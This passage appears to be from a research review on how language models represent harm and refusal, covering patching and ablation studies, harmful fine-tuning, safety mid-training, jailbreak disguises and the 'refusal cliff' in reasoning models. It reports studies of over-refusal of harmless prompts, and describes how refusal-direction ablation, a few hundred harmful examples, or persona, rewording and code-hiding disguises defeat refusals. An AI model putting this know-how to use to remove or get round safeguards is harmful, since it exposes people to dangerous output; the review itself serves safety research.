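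*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar order in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its many subnetworks. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts was largest at layer 9, at only 0.95 standard deviations. The change in activations that accompanied refusal kept growing and was about six times as large at layer 18 as at layer 11. At every layer, this change was nearly at right angles to the harm direction, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 temporarily affected refusal words, but the effect disappeared before the output. Zhao and colleagues did produce refusals by adding a harm direction to other models, so whether adding it is enough to cause refusal may depend on the model, the layer or the strength.

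In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) ran a more detailed search for individual attention heads that start the process. The search used prompts on sensitive subjects, each paired with a similarly worded control. In activation interchange, or patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt but replaces an activation with the corresponding one from the paired prompt. If giving a head its control activation makes the response to the sensitive prompt more like the response to the control, the head carried something the response depended on. The reverse swap tests whether the head's activation from the sensitive prompt is enough to change the response to the control.

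Frank measured responses by the probability that the model assigned to a fixed ordinary answer. This probability differs between the two prompts. For the strongest candidate head in each model, the table gives the share of this difference that a swap accounts for and the number of later heads that contributed less to refusal when Frank disabled the candidate.

| Model | Control activation in sensitive prompt (%) | Sensitive activation in control prompt (%) | Later heads weakened |
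|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13 | 0.34 | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.45 | 1.34 | 2 of 3 |

Frank calls the candidate head a gate and the later heads amplifiers. The effects on later heads support this order, but Phi still refused all 30 test prompts after Frank disabled its gate. Disabling 26 heads across several layers reduced refusals to 18. A similar intervention on a group of heads in Gemma reduced refusals only from 30 to 29. Frank's test cases also included political censorship, so parts of this circuit may respond more to political sensitivity than to harm.

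### Swapping moral content between matched requests

These findings don't show what information the heads carry to the point where the model begins its reply. Reblitz-Richardson investigated this in OLMo-3-7B by asking whether refusal depends on the same information the model uses for moral judgements. If it does, improving a model's moral understanding might also improve its refusals.

The experiment uses pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite moral status. For example, one might ask for help embezzling an employer's money and the other for help managing it honestly. Reblitz-Richardson swapped information between the two requests in the heads that write to the last template token, then measured the effect at that token by projecting onto two directions. One is the refusal direction, and the other separates approving from disapproving moral judgements.

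No single attention head carries the refusal signal in OLMo. The strongest head accounts for 11.7% of the heads' total contribution by the measure used, the top ten account for 45%, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. Reblitz-Richardson measured the signal at layer 16 of 32 and found that MLP layers supply 38% of it there. This measurement excludes the late MLP layers, which may explain why the share seems low compared with the results of Weng and colleagues.

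A full swap transfers everything that differs between two requests, including their topic and wording. To isolate moral content, Reblitz-Richardson compared morally loaded sentences with neutral ones, such as a sentence about returning extra change and another about counting it. This gave a ranked list of directions that capture the differences. A restricted swap then transfers only the part of the difference between the two requests that lies along the first $k$ of these moral directions.

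Let $h$ be the original activation, $d$ the difference between the two requests, and $P_k d$ the part of $d$ along the first $k$ moral directions. If $s$ is either the refusal score or the judgement score, the transfer coefficient is

$$R(k) = \frac{s(h + P_k d) - s(h)}{s(h + d) - s(h)},$$

with the changes averaged over pairs. A value of 0.66 means that swapping only this moral content changes the score 66% as much as swapping everything. If a score did not depend on moral content at all, its coefficient would stay near zero however many directions the swap included.

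| Moral directions swapped | Judgement | Refusal | 95% interval for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

The judgement score kept rising as more moral directions were swapped, while the refusal score levelled off after three. Swapping along random directions had almost no effect on either score. The continued rise in the judgement score shows that the additional directions carried information the model could use, so a lack of such information does not explain why refusal levelled off.

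Reblitz-Richardson also swapped only the harm direction. This gave a refusal coefficient of 0.33, close to the level at which adding more moral content stops affecting refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes from this that refusal in OLMo depends on harm and only slightly on the rest of the model's moral knowledge.

The evidence supports the part about moral knowledge better than the part about harm. One harm direction reproduces only a third of the effect of a full swap (a coefficient of 0.33), and about 76% of the effect on refusal comes from outside the 16 moral directions. These shares overlap, so they do not add up to a total. Much of what changes the refusal score in this experiment therefore remains unidentified. It could include kinds of harm that a single direction misses or differences in wording between the paired requests.

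The effects are also small, and the experiment could reliably detect only changes of at least 0.024 in the refusal score. In the original set of 23 pairs, a full swap changed the score by 0.083 and a harm-only swap changed it by 0.026. After Reblitz-Richardson removed the harm direction from the moral content, what remained still changed the score by 0.013. The confidence interval for that change excludes zero, but the change is below the detection limit, so it is only weak evidence that refusal uses moral information other than harm.

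Adding 19 new pairs brought the total to 42. The new pairs alone gave a similar refusal curve but an inconclusive verdict. They did not retest the judgement figures, which come from pairs common to all the runs. Reblitz-Richardson reports no interval for the gap between judgement and refusal at each step in the table. A related comparison, which swaps the moral content as a whole, gives an estimated difference of 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39. The interval includes zero, so these data do not rule out that moral content affects both scores equally. Reblitz-Richardson calculates that resolving the difference would take about 140 pairs.

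These scores are also hard to connect to behaviour in OLMo, because it seldom refuses requests whose only sign of harm is the user's intent. It refused about 17% of such requests at the most severe level of a graded series, but more than half of an ordinary collection of harmful requests. The coefficients describe movement along an internal direction, and a movement of this size may not change any reply.

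In another experiment on OLMo, Reblitz-Richardson removed the judgement direction at layer 16 and tested the model on 100 harmful requests. Refusals rose from 62 to 74, while removing any of five random directions changed none. Moral judgement may therefore have some influence on refusal after all, or the judgement direction may lie close to something else that does. Removing the refusal direction at the same layer made the model refuse 33 requests it had previously answered and answer 17 it had previously refused, even though removing that direction through the model's weights had eliminated refusals. The results of such tests can therefore depend on where and how a researcher removes a direction.

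### Differences between model families

Reblitz-Richardson ran versions of the swapping experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama measurement comes from layer 12, and OLMo's figures at the same layer are included for comparison.

| Model | Refusal, moral content swapped | Judgement, moral content swapped | Refusal, harm direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
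| OLMo-3-7B, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | not given |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.12 above refusal | 0.38 |

In Llama, moral content affects refusal about as much as it affects judgement. The harm direction alone accounts for a larger share of the effect than in OLMo, but refusal also responds to moral content that this direction does not capture. This fits the earlier finding that removing the refusal direction made Llama's moral judgements less accurate, while OLMo's and Qwen's changed little.

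The result for OLMo is also weaker at layer 12, where the gap between judgement and refusal is 0.10, compared with 0.42 at layer 16. The choice of layer was partly discretionary, though Reblitz-Richardson still classifies OLMo as depending on harm at layer 12.

Qwen falls between the other two models. Its refusal coefficient of 0.54 is above the 0.38 for harm alone, so refusal probably depends on more than the single harm direction. With only 19 pairs, the 0.12 gap between refusal and judgement has an interval from −0.04 to 0.25, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson therefore records the result as indeterminate.

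There is no swapping result for GPT-OSS-20B, whose decisions can also change with its written reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson instead compared directions within that reasoning. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the direction for moral content unrelated to harm. This suggests that refusal is more closely connected to harm than to other moral content, but it does not show that refusal depends on either one.

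The depth at which refusal is determined also seems to differ between models. Reblitz-Richardson swapped harmful content in or out at layer 16 of Llama, using 36 pairs of requests near the point where Llama refuses about half the time. Swapping it in raised the refusal score by 0.142, but swapping it out changed the score by only −0.014, with an interval that includes zero. Swapping it out at layers 8, 12 and 14 lowered the score. By layer 16, harmful content that Llama has already processed apparently affects refusal in a form that no longer depends on the original signal. In OLMo and Qwen, swapping harmful content out still lowered the score at the layer where Reblitz-Richardson measured refusal.

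Something similar might contribute to the asymmetry in Haiku, where raising the harm signal on one answer worked better than lowering it on the other. Goel and colleagues had to intervene on the harm feature at earlier layers, and at more of them, than on the refusal feature. But they did not test whether the timing explains the asymmetry, and redundant harm features could also account for it.

Reblitz-Richardson proposes that refusals based on a narrow harm signal are easier to reverse than those based on broader moral content. OLMo, Llama and GPT-OSS fit that pattern, but they also differ in developer, size and training, and Qwen's result is too uncertain to help. Testing the proposal would require models that differ in only one of these respects, such as two versions of the same base model with and without training in written reasoning.

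## What pretraining, safety training and harmful fine-tuning each change

A model may acquire its harm signal and its refusal signal at different stages of training. Pretraining text is full of crimes, accidents and their consequences, but contains far fewer examples of an assistant refusing a request. If the signals come from different stages, later training could damage one and leave the other in place. Ai2 publishes checkpoints of its OLMo-3 model, or copies saved during training, so researchers can look for both signals long before the model becomes an assistant.

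### Moral content and refusal in OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson used these checkpoints to track the model's representation of moral content, which is related to the harm signal but broader. The representation consists of three directions, each the difference in means between moral and neutral text in one dataset. Reblitz-Richardson measured it at 25 points in pretraining and later training.

The comparisons between checkpoints use cosine similarity,

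$$\cos\theta = \frac{u^{\top}v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which depends on the angle $\theta$ between two directions $u$ and $v$ but not on their lengths. Converting the figures to angles makes them easier to read.

| Comparison in OLMo-3 | Cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Moral representation, step 1,000 and end of pretraining | 0.869 | 30° |
| Moral representation, late and end of pretraining | 0.999 | 3° |
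| Moral representation, before and after supervised fine-tuning | 0.757 | 41° |
| Refusal direction, base model and finished assistant | 0.155 | 81° |
| Matched random directions, exceeded in 5% of cases | 0.070 | 86° |
| Two unrelated directions, typical value | 0.012 | 89° |

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. Their typical similarity is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, or 0.012 for $d = 4{,}096$. The similarity of 0.155 between the base model's direction and the later refusal direction is above chance and about twice the level of the matched control. But the base model's direction accounts for only 0.155², or 2.4%, of the later direction's squared length.

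The moral representation took shape early and was already within 30° of its final pretrained form at step 1,000. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations, then rotated it by 41°, more than it changed between step 1,000 and the end of pretraining. Later training on preferences and rewards left it almost unchanged, with similarities of 0.757 to 0.759. Reblitz-Richardson describes this as a single rotation that reorients the model's moral comprehension without teaching it again. Part of the evidence is a probe that separated moral from neutral text with 100% accuracy at every checkpoint. Because its accuracy was at the maximum from the start, the probe couldn't have detected an improvement, and it may be responding to vocabulary.

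For refusal, Reblitz-Richardson computed a precursor direction in the base model from the same contrast that gives the refusal direction in the assistant. The two directions had low similarity. Noise does not explain this, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly. The precursor also wasn't gradually turning into the refusal direction. Over 13 late checkpoints, its similarity to its own final form rose from 0.93 to 1.0, while its similarity to the assistant's refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

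Reblitz-Richardson compares a similarity of 0.155 for refusal with one of 0.999 for moral content. This overstates the difference, because the 0.999 is between two points within pretraining, while the 0.155 is between a base model and an assistant. Between the base model and the assistant, the similarity for moral content is 0.757. That is still much higher than 0.155, which supports the view that later training built most of OLMo's refusal direction.

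It is less clear what the precursor represents. A base model that rarely refuses may still process harmful and harmless requests differently, and the precursor could mostly reflect that difference. The precursor overlapped with the moral representation slightly more than the matched control did (0.33 against 0.291). The assistant's refusal direction overlapped with it less than its own control did (0.14 against 0.26), which fits the earlier finding that swapping moral content changed OLMo's refusal score only slightly. The refusal direction is also among the 10% of directions along which the model's activations vary least, which may be why removing it from OLMo affects little else.

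None of this tracks the harm signal itself. The closest evidence comes from Maruyama and Pace's study of another OLMo model and Tsatsos's probes on base models. Both suggest that base models already carry some information about harm beyond vocabulary.

### How a base model can refuse

*Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. These results conflict with Arditi and colleagues' description of refusal as a behaviour that develops only in fine-tuning.

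A base model continues whatever text it receives. The experimenters formatted their prompts as conversations between a user and an assistant, where a refusal is a plausible reply to a harmful request. One commenter suggested that a base model would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". In another test, the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare conversation format. It refused all of them when the prompt included an introduction describing a helpful assistant, although many of these refusals claimed that the assistant didn't understand or wasn't able to help.

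To refuse in this way, a model must respond differently to harmful and harmless requests and must have learned what refusals look like. It does not need the direction that later controls refusal in the assistant. The base version of LLaMA 1 may refuse without that direction. It gave short, blunt refusals, and ablating the refusal direction did not stop them. Adding the direction computed from the base model tended to produce claims of incompetence. In Vicuna, the chat model built on LLaMA 1, ablating a direction computed from the chat model suppressed refusals, but ablating the one from the base model did not.

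The results for Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 are harder to reconcile with the OLMo result. Adding a refusal direction from either the base or the chat model made the base models refuse over 88% of harmful requests, and ablating the direction almost eliminated their refusals. The post concludes that chat training strengthened a refusal mechanism the base models already had.

Their pretraining data may be part of the reason. Commenters pointed out that Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction-following examples and text written by its predecessor, Qwen 1.5, and they suspected something similar in Qwen 1.5's own data. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data. Such models have arguably had some assistant training during pretraining. LLaMA 1 cannot have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's replies, since its training data predates ChatGPT, yet it still refused about half of the harmful requests.

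The two studies also measure different things. Joad and colleagues found that directions at nearly right angles to one another could all make Gemma refuse, so a chat model's direction might produce refusals in a base model that doesn't normally use it. The ablation result is better evidence that the two models share a mechanism. With three models in one study and one in the other, the most likely interpretation is that how much of the refusal mechanism a base model already has depends on what its developer put into pretraining.

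### What survives harmful fine-tuning

Developers and users can reverse safety training by fine-tuning a model on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that this reversed refusals but left the harm signal at the last instruction token largely unchanged. They also report little effect on the model's "belief" about refusal. If that is right, the fine-tuned model still processes the request much like one it would refuse, and fine-tuning changes a later step in producing the reply. This seems to conflict with their own finding that activations at the last template token group by whether the model is about to refuse or comply.

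In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) used a few hundred harmful examples to fine-tune five models that can write code. They estimated how likely each model was to open its reply to a harmful request with one of 22 refusal phrases. This probability was between 0.52 and 0.92 before fine-tuning, depending on the model, and between 0.03 and 0.07 afterwards. The share of harmful coding requests that the models complied with rose from 52% to 95% on average. In the one model where Tian and colleagues compared training sets, general harmful examples weakened refusals of malicious coding requests more than code-specific ones did, so the fine-tuning probably damages something that refusals on different subjects share.

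Tian and colleagues then trained harm probes on three of the models, at the last token of the prompt. In the later layers, the probes' AUC stayed above 0.97 after fine-tuning, even though the fine-tuned models complied with about 97% to 98% of harmful requests on one test. This shows that harmful and harmless requests remain separable, though the separation could partly reflect wording. Because they trained a new probe for each version of each model, the result doesn't show that the original harm signal is intact.

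Across the five models, fine-tuning turned the harm direction by an average of 54.4°, with 72° in Llama-3.2-3B and 69° in Llama-3.1-8B. This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, but the difference may come from the token where the direction was measured. Contrasting harmful and harmless prompts at the end of the prompt is close to how Arditi and colleagues found a *refusal* direction. In a model that refuses properly, the direction this gives probably mixes harm with refusal.

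Suppose that this contrast is $h + r$ before fine-tuning, where $h$ is the harm part and $r$ is a refusal part at right angles to it. If fine-tuning removes $r$ and does nothing to $h$, the direction turns by

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

Losing the refusal part would turn the direction by 54.4° if that part were about 1.4 times as long as the harm part. The whole rotation could therefore happen without any change in how the model represents harm. This would also fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that the same fine-tuning changes very little at the last instruction token, where the refusal part should be small.

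A defence that Tian and colleagues tested gives some support for this. During the harmful fine-tuning, they also trained each model on eight harmful prompts to keep its original predictions for the first word of its reply and to complete a standard refusal. The harm direction then turned by only 20.4°, even though the defence never used it. Preserving refusal evidently preserved much of the direction, although the training may also have protected the harm part. Even if the harm part is untouched, a probe fitted before undefended fine-tuning and not refitted would pick up only about 58% of the remaining separation at the average angle of 54.4° (cos 54.4° ≈ 0.58).

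Tian and colleagues also report that harmful fine-tuning suppressed 44% to 55% of the neurons that had responded most to harmful requests. Random changes would also suppress about half of them, so this is weaker evidence of damage to recognition than it sounds.

The study's most puzzling result is that fine-tuning made the models refuse many more harmless requests. The five models fully refused 4.34% of the harmless XSTest prompts before fine-tuning and 58.95% afterwards, even though they now helped with nearly every malicious coding request. So the fine-tuning had not removed the ability to refuse. It may have broken the link between a request's harmfulness and its refusal, or its effect may differ between coding requests and everyday questions, since the two tests differ in subject as well as in harmfulness.

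The opening words are also an incomplete measure of refusal. Tian and colleagues examined 100 requests for which a version of Qwen2.5-Coder fine-tuned on harmful code still had at least a 0.6 probability of opening with a refusal. In 74 of them, the reply went on to give harmful content. Their defence experiments support this. Models complied with 71.91% of harmful requests when only the first-word predictions were preserved, 43.34% when they were trained on the complete refusal text, and 23.05% when both methods were used.

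### Reusing functions from pretraining

Why would a few hundred examples be enough to undo so much training? One possibility is that fine-tuning doesn't have to build anything new. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied this at the level of single neurons in the MLP layers. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is, so a layer's contribution is

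$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i(h)\, w_i,$$

where $a_i(h)$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is its vector. A neuron's function therefore has two parts, the inputs that activate it and the vector it adds.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. They studied models deliberately trained to have faults, including emergent misalignment and hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, and report that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. If harmful fine-tuning works the same way, it could make a model answer harmful requests using the functions it already has for ordinary helpful answers, without changing the neurons that detect harm. Safety training may likewise have made greater use of refusals the base model could already write. Both ideas extend a result about other trained behaviours, so they need their own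 tests.

Their results on "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, are a close parallel. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than delete it, so a change in what the model wrote was a poor guide to what it still represented.

### Whether earlier safety training lasts longer

If late safety training is easy to undo, developers might do better to start sooner. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that separated harm from refusal, tested a stage between pretraining and the usual assistant training. The base model wrote its own training material about harmful and ordinary prompts, and another model filtered it. The material followed the same outline for both kinds of prompt, covering what the user wants, which facts matter, what an answer might lead to and how best to respond. The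 researchers wanted to teach the reasons for a refusal along with the refusal.

The researchers scored models by the share of harmful requests and jailbreaks that succeeded. In Qwen3-4B, mid-training lowered that share from 34.1% to 6.6% before any assistant training. They then fine-tuned several versions of the model on general examples, with or without safety examples mixed in. Safety Pretraining and Alignment Pretraining are earlier methods that also add safety material before fine-tuning.

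| Safety material before fine-tuning | Attacks that succeed after mixed fine-tuning (%) | After general-only fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 13.6 |
| Safety Pretraining | 7.7 | 17.3 |
| Alignment Pretraining | 7.3 | 14.5 |
| Safety mid-training | 5.5 | 7.6 |

The mid-trained model was the safest in both columns. It was 2.1 percentage points less safe without safety examples, compared with 2.8 for the model with no earlier safety material, so most of its advantage here comes from starting safer rather than losing safety more slowly. The loss was larger with the two older methods, which suggests that the effect of early safety data doesn't automatically last.

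Reinforcement learning results are a clearer sign that the effect of mid-training on safety lasts. When Zhao, Jiang and colleagues left safety prompts and safety rewards out of reinforcement learning, the ordinary Qwen3-4B ended with a safety score 13.2 points lower than when they included them. For the mid-trained version, the difference was 1.4 points.

They also used the same reasoning examples in two ways on the Qwen3-4B base model. Attack success was 22.8% when the examples were used as ordinary fine-tuning data, the same as with standard fine-tuning, but fell to 7.5% when they were used as mid-training data. The researchers attribute the difference to the training stage. However, the base model received the examples straight after pretraining in both cases, so the difference may come from how it trained on them rather than how early. Mid-training, for instance, makes the model predict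 the prompts as well as the answers.

All of this later training used harmless data, so the results don't show whether mid-training would withstand the kind of fine-tuning that Tian and colleagues used, which is a harder test. The lower rate of successful attacks could mean that the harm signal became stronger, or only that the model acted on it more often. The proportion of harmful prompts in the material also mattered. When all the prompts were harmful, attack success fell to zero, but over-refusal rose sharply.

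### A response or an understanding

People often say that safety training teaches a model a response and not an understanding. The part about understanding has reasonable support, because information about harm and moral content appears during pretraining, before any safety training. It is still uncertain how much of this information concerns meaning.

The harm signal survives harmful fine-tuning, which shows that a model can stop refusing while keeping its information about harm. This is weaker evidence for this argument than it might seem, because it doesn't show which stage of training supplied that information. Safety training could have sharpened the model's recognition of harm and still left refusal easy to remove. Only comparing a base model with its safety-trained version can show what safety training taught. The OLMo comparison doesn't isolate safety training, because supervised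 fine-tuning also teaches everything else about being an assistant. Something in that stage rotated the moral representation by 41°, so the stage changed more than the wording of replies.

Some base models can already write refusals, and they do so far more often for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Safety training may mostly make the connection between recognizing harm and refusing stronger and more regular. Lindsey and colleagues suspected something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A broken connection would also explain why the code models helped with malware and refused harmless questions.

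On this view, safety mid-training might work by giving a model more connections between harm and refusal, or by improving its recognition of harm. The results reported by the method's developers are compatible with both explanations. Measuring the harm signal at the last instruction token before and after mid-training, on prompts matched for wording, would help distinguish them.

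## Harm recognised during reasoning or writing without a refusal

Most of the measurements described so far stop at the last template token, before the model has written anything. Each token the model then writes becomes input for the next, so harm that was hard to detect in the request may be obvious in the half-written answer. If recognition controlled refusal at every point, a model would stop writing once its harm signal rose. Researchers have looked for this in ordinary replies and in the long reasoning that some models write before they answer.

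### Safety training and the first tokens of a reply

Qi and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) explains why this would happen in a model that doesn't reason in writing. The model's first tokens already begin the answer, typically with an apology or an agreement, so it has to choose between refusing and complying at the boundary between prompt and reply. According to *HARC*, the idea gets strong support from attacks that fine-tune the model and from attacks that supply the opening of the reply, so that the model only has to continue it.

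Some arithmetic shows why this would leave a model exposed. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that the model turns to a refusal at token $t$, given that it has not done so already. The probability that a reply of $T$ tokens contains no refusal is

$$P(\text{no refusal}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\rho_t).$$

As an invented example, suppose that $\rho_1$ is 0.95 for harmful requests and every later $\rho_t$ is zero. The model then answers 5% of them. A disguise that lowers $\rho_1$ to 0.05 raises this to 95%, because the model never refuses later. But if the model also had a 2% chance of starting to refuse at each of the next 150 tokens, it would complete only about 5% of its replies to disguised requests. Even a weak link between harm and refusal during writing would therefore prevent most of the harmful replies.

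The 2024 idea is about what a model writes, so it doesn't explain whether the model stops recognising harm after the opening or continues to recognise it with no effect. Tian and colleagues also found many replies that began with a refusal but still gave the harmful content.

### Measuring harm and refusal within a reply

*HARC*, published in July 2026, extended the analysis of the two prompt-side directions to the reply. Its main analysis covers Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers averaged the residual stream over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of reply: ordinary answers to harmless prompts, refusals of harmful prompts, and harmful answers. The models normally refuse harmful prompts, so the researchers ablated the refusal direction to obtain the harmful answers.

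If $B$, $R$ and $H$ are the average activations for the ordinary answers, refusals and harmful answers, the two directions, before scaling to length one, are

$$v_{\text{harm}} = H - B, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}} = R - H.$$

Both sides of the refusal contrast are replies to harmful prompts, so the subject of the request should largely cancel out. The harm contrast does not control for subject in this way, so it may capture topic and vocabulary, as many harm probes do.

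The similarity between the two directions gives some information about this. At layer 27 it was 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. By the definitions above, a positive similarity means that

$$(H - B)^{\top}R > (H - B)^{\top}H,$$

so the average refusal scores higher on the harm direction than the average harmful answer does. A short refusal contains little or no harmful text, so the direction can't simply be detecting harmful words in the reply. It may reflect the harmfulness of the request, which attention can carry forward, or it may be partly a refusal direction. The ablation could also have lowered the scores of the harmful answers, if it was still running when the researchers recorded the activations.

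The overlap in Qwen makes the two signals hard to tell apart within a reply. Qwen's harm direction in the reply also had a similarity of only 0.31 to its harm direction in the request, so a harm signal that seems to return during writing may be rather different from the one that was missing earlier.

### Three types of disguise

*HARC* applied these measurements to successful jailbreaks of three broad types: giving the model a persona, rewording the request to seem innocent, and hiding the request in computer code. The results below are for Llama at layer 27.

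| Type of request | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | low | low | low |
| Harmful, undisguised | high | high | high |
| Persona | high | low | high |
| Rewording | below harmless requests | high | high |
| Hidden in code | low | low | moderate |

The persona requests are the clearest case of a model recognising harm without refusing. Llama's harm signal was high when it finished reading the request, but its refusal signal was low and it gave the harmful answer.

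The harm signal for reworded requests fell below its level for ordinary harmless requests. *HARC* suggests that the rewording makes these requests look like educational or safety-minded questions. The refusal signal was active, but the model still answered. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which states that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. The result suggests that a raised refusal signal before the reply isn't always enough to produce a refusal.

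Requests hidden in code produced little of either signal, so the model had almost nothing to act on before it started writing.

The pattern is less consistent in Qwen. *HARC* describes persona and reworded requests as scoring moderate to high on both directions at one layer, but also reports that rewording pushed the harm signal below zero across much of the network. Only the requests hidden in code clearly resembled harmless ones in both models.

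During the replies, both signals were about as strong for persona and reworded requests as for undisguised harmful ones. They were weaker in replies to requests hidden in code, but still stronger than in ordinary answers. In Llama, the harm signal was strong from about layer 8 to layer 28 for persona and reworded requests, so the result doesn't depend on choosing one particular layer.

*HARC* concludes that the signals come too late to redirect a reply the model has already committed to. This refines the 2024 idea that safety training is shallow. Training may mostly affect how a reply begins, but the model can continue to register harm well after that point, sometimes for the first time.

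The evidence that the signals come too late to cause a refusal is mostly circumstantial. *HARC* plots each type of request at the token where its signals peak, which shows that the signals appear at some point but not how soon. It doesn't test whether the model would refuse if the same signals were produced earlier in the reply. The signals might instead be ineffective at any point, because safety training rarely taught the model to stop in the middle of an answer. *HARC* goes on to propose a training method that links the two directions within the reply as well as before it, and this is a more direct test of whether a late signal can still lead to a refusal.

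### A drop in the refusal score at the end of reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often many paragraphs long, before their final answer. Fixed markers separate the two. The chain of thought gives these models much more opportunity to notice harm before answering, yet many readily answer harmful requests.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, examined this with a probe that estimates how likely the model is to refuse. For the activation $h_j$ at token $j$, the refusal score is

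$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h_j) = \sigma(W^{\top}h_j + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. They trained the probe on activations from the last layer, at the final token of the markers that close the reasoning. It was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

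In models that did badly on safety tests, the score for harmful requests rose gradually, then levelled off at about the same value as in safer models from the same family. It fell abruptly at the closing markers, and the model then complied. Yin and colleagues call this fall the "refusal cliff". In models that did well on the tests, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, the score dropped little or not at all, and in some it rose as the reasoning ended.

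Yin and colleagues interpret the plateau as a sign that the model has identified the harm and intends to refuse. But the probe learned to distinguish harmful prompts that the model refused from harmless prompts that it answered. As with the direction that Arditi and colleagues found, this contrast can't separate harm from refusal. Yin and colleagues therefore infer recognition of harm from a high refusal score, and the plateau might equally reflect the vocabulary of a dangerous subject.

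Scores on the plateau are also less reliable than scores at the end of the reasoning, because the probe was trained only on activations from the end. Zhao and colleagues found that activations only a few tokens apart can differ in whether they group by harm or by refusal. A score from the middle of the reasoning may therefore mean something different from a score at the closing markers. If so, part of the drop would come from using one probe for both.

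Evidence from one experiment by Yin and colleagues depends less on the probe. When they cut the reasoning short and forced the model to answer, it refused more often and the score dropped less. Something in the longer reasoning evidently makes these models more likely to comply.

### The attention heads behind the drop

The closing markers are nearly the same in every conversation. If the score falls there for some requests and not others, the difference must come from what attention brings in from earlier text. Yin and colleagues therefore measured how each attention head contributes to the score at the closing markers. Before the final conversion to a probability, the probe is a weighted sum, so they could apply it to one head's output at a time:

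$$s_{i,k} = W^{\top}\Delta h_{i,k} + b.$$

Here $\Delta h_{i,k}$ is the vector that head $k$ in layer $i$ adds to the residual stream. Most heads had little effect on refusal, but a few, mainly in later layers, strongly suppressed it. Disabling the 3% of heads that suppressed refusal most brought the share of harmful requests that succeeded below 10%. For comparison, two of the models, which DeepSeek built on Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, originally gave harmful answers to about 32% and 31% of requests in one test set.

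This is good evidence that these heads affect the outcome. But the calculation counts only each head's direct contribution, not its effect through later layers. It also leaves out the MLP layers, which Weng and colleagues found contribute more to refusal than attention does. Yin and colleagues warn that a model can compensate for disabled heads and that disabling many can severely degrade its text. They measured the effect only on harmful requests, so the intervention might also have made the models refuse harmless ones.

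They used the drop to choose examples for safety training, a method they call Cliff-as-a-Judge. For each candidate, they subtracted the final refusal score from the highest score during the reasoning. A large difference marks a request that the model seemed ready to refuse but did not. From about 40,000 examples, they selected the 700 with the largest differences, fine-tuned the two DeepSeek models on them, and compared the results with those from other ways of choosing data.

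| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, Llama 8B / Qwen 7B (% harmful) | WildJailbreak, Llama 8B / Qwen 7B (% harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 32.0 / 31.2 | 19.0 / 38.0 |
| Full set | about 40,000 | 2.5 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 1.0 |
| Chosen by keywords | about 21,600 | 1.0 / 2.5 | 5.2 / 2.4 |
| Chosen by a language model | about 5,600 | 4.0 / 1.5 | 6.5 / 1.8 |
| Chosen by the drop | 700 | 5.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 / 6.0 |

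Training on the 700 examples achieved most of the improvement from the full set, though the models still gave harmful answers 2 to 5 percentage points more often. They lost slightly less accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. The comparison doesn't include 700 examples chosen at random. Since a few hundred examples can undo safety training, a few hundred might also restore much of it, whatever their refusal scores.

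### Where reasoning models decide

Yamaguchi and colleagues examined which parts of a model's written reasoning change whether it refuses. They gave four open-weight models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote five separate chains of thought, then five answers to follow each one. A second model scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

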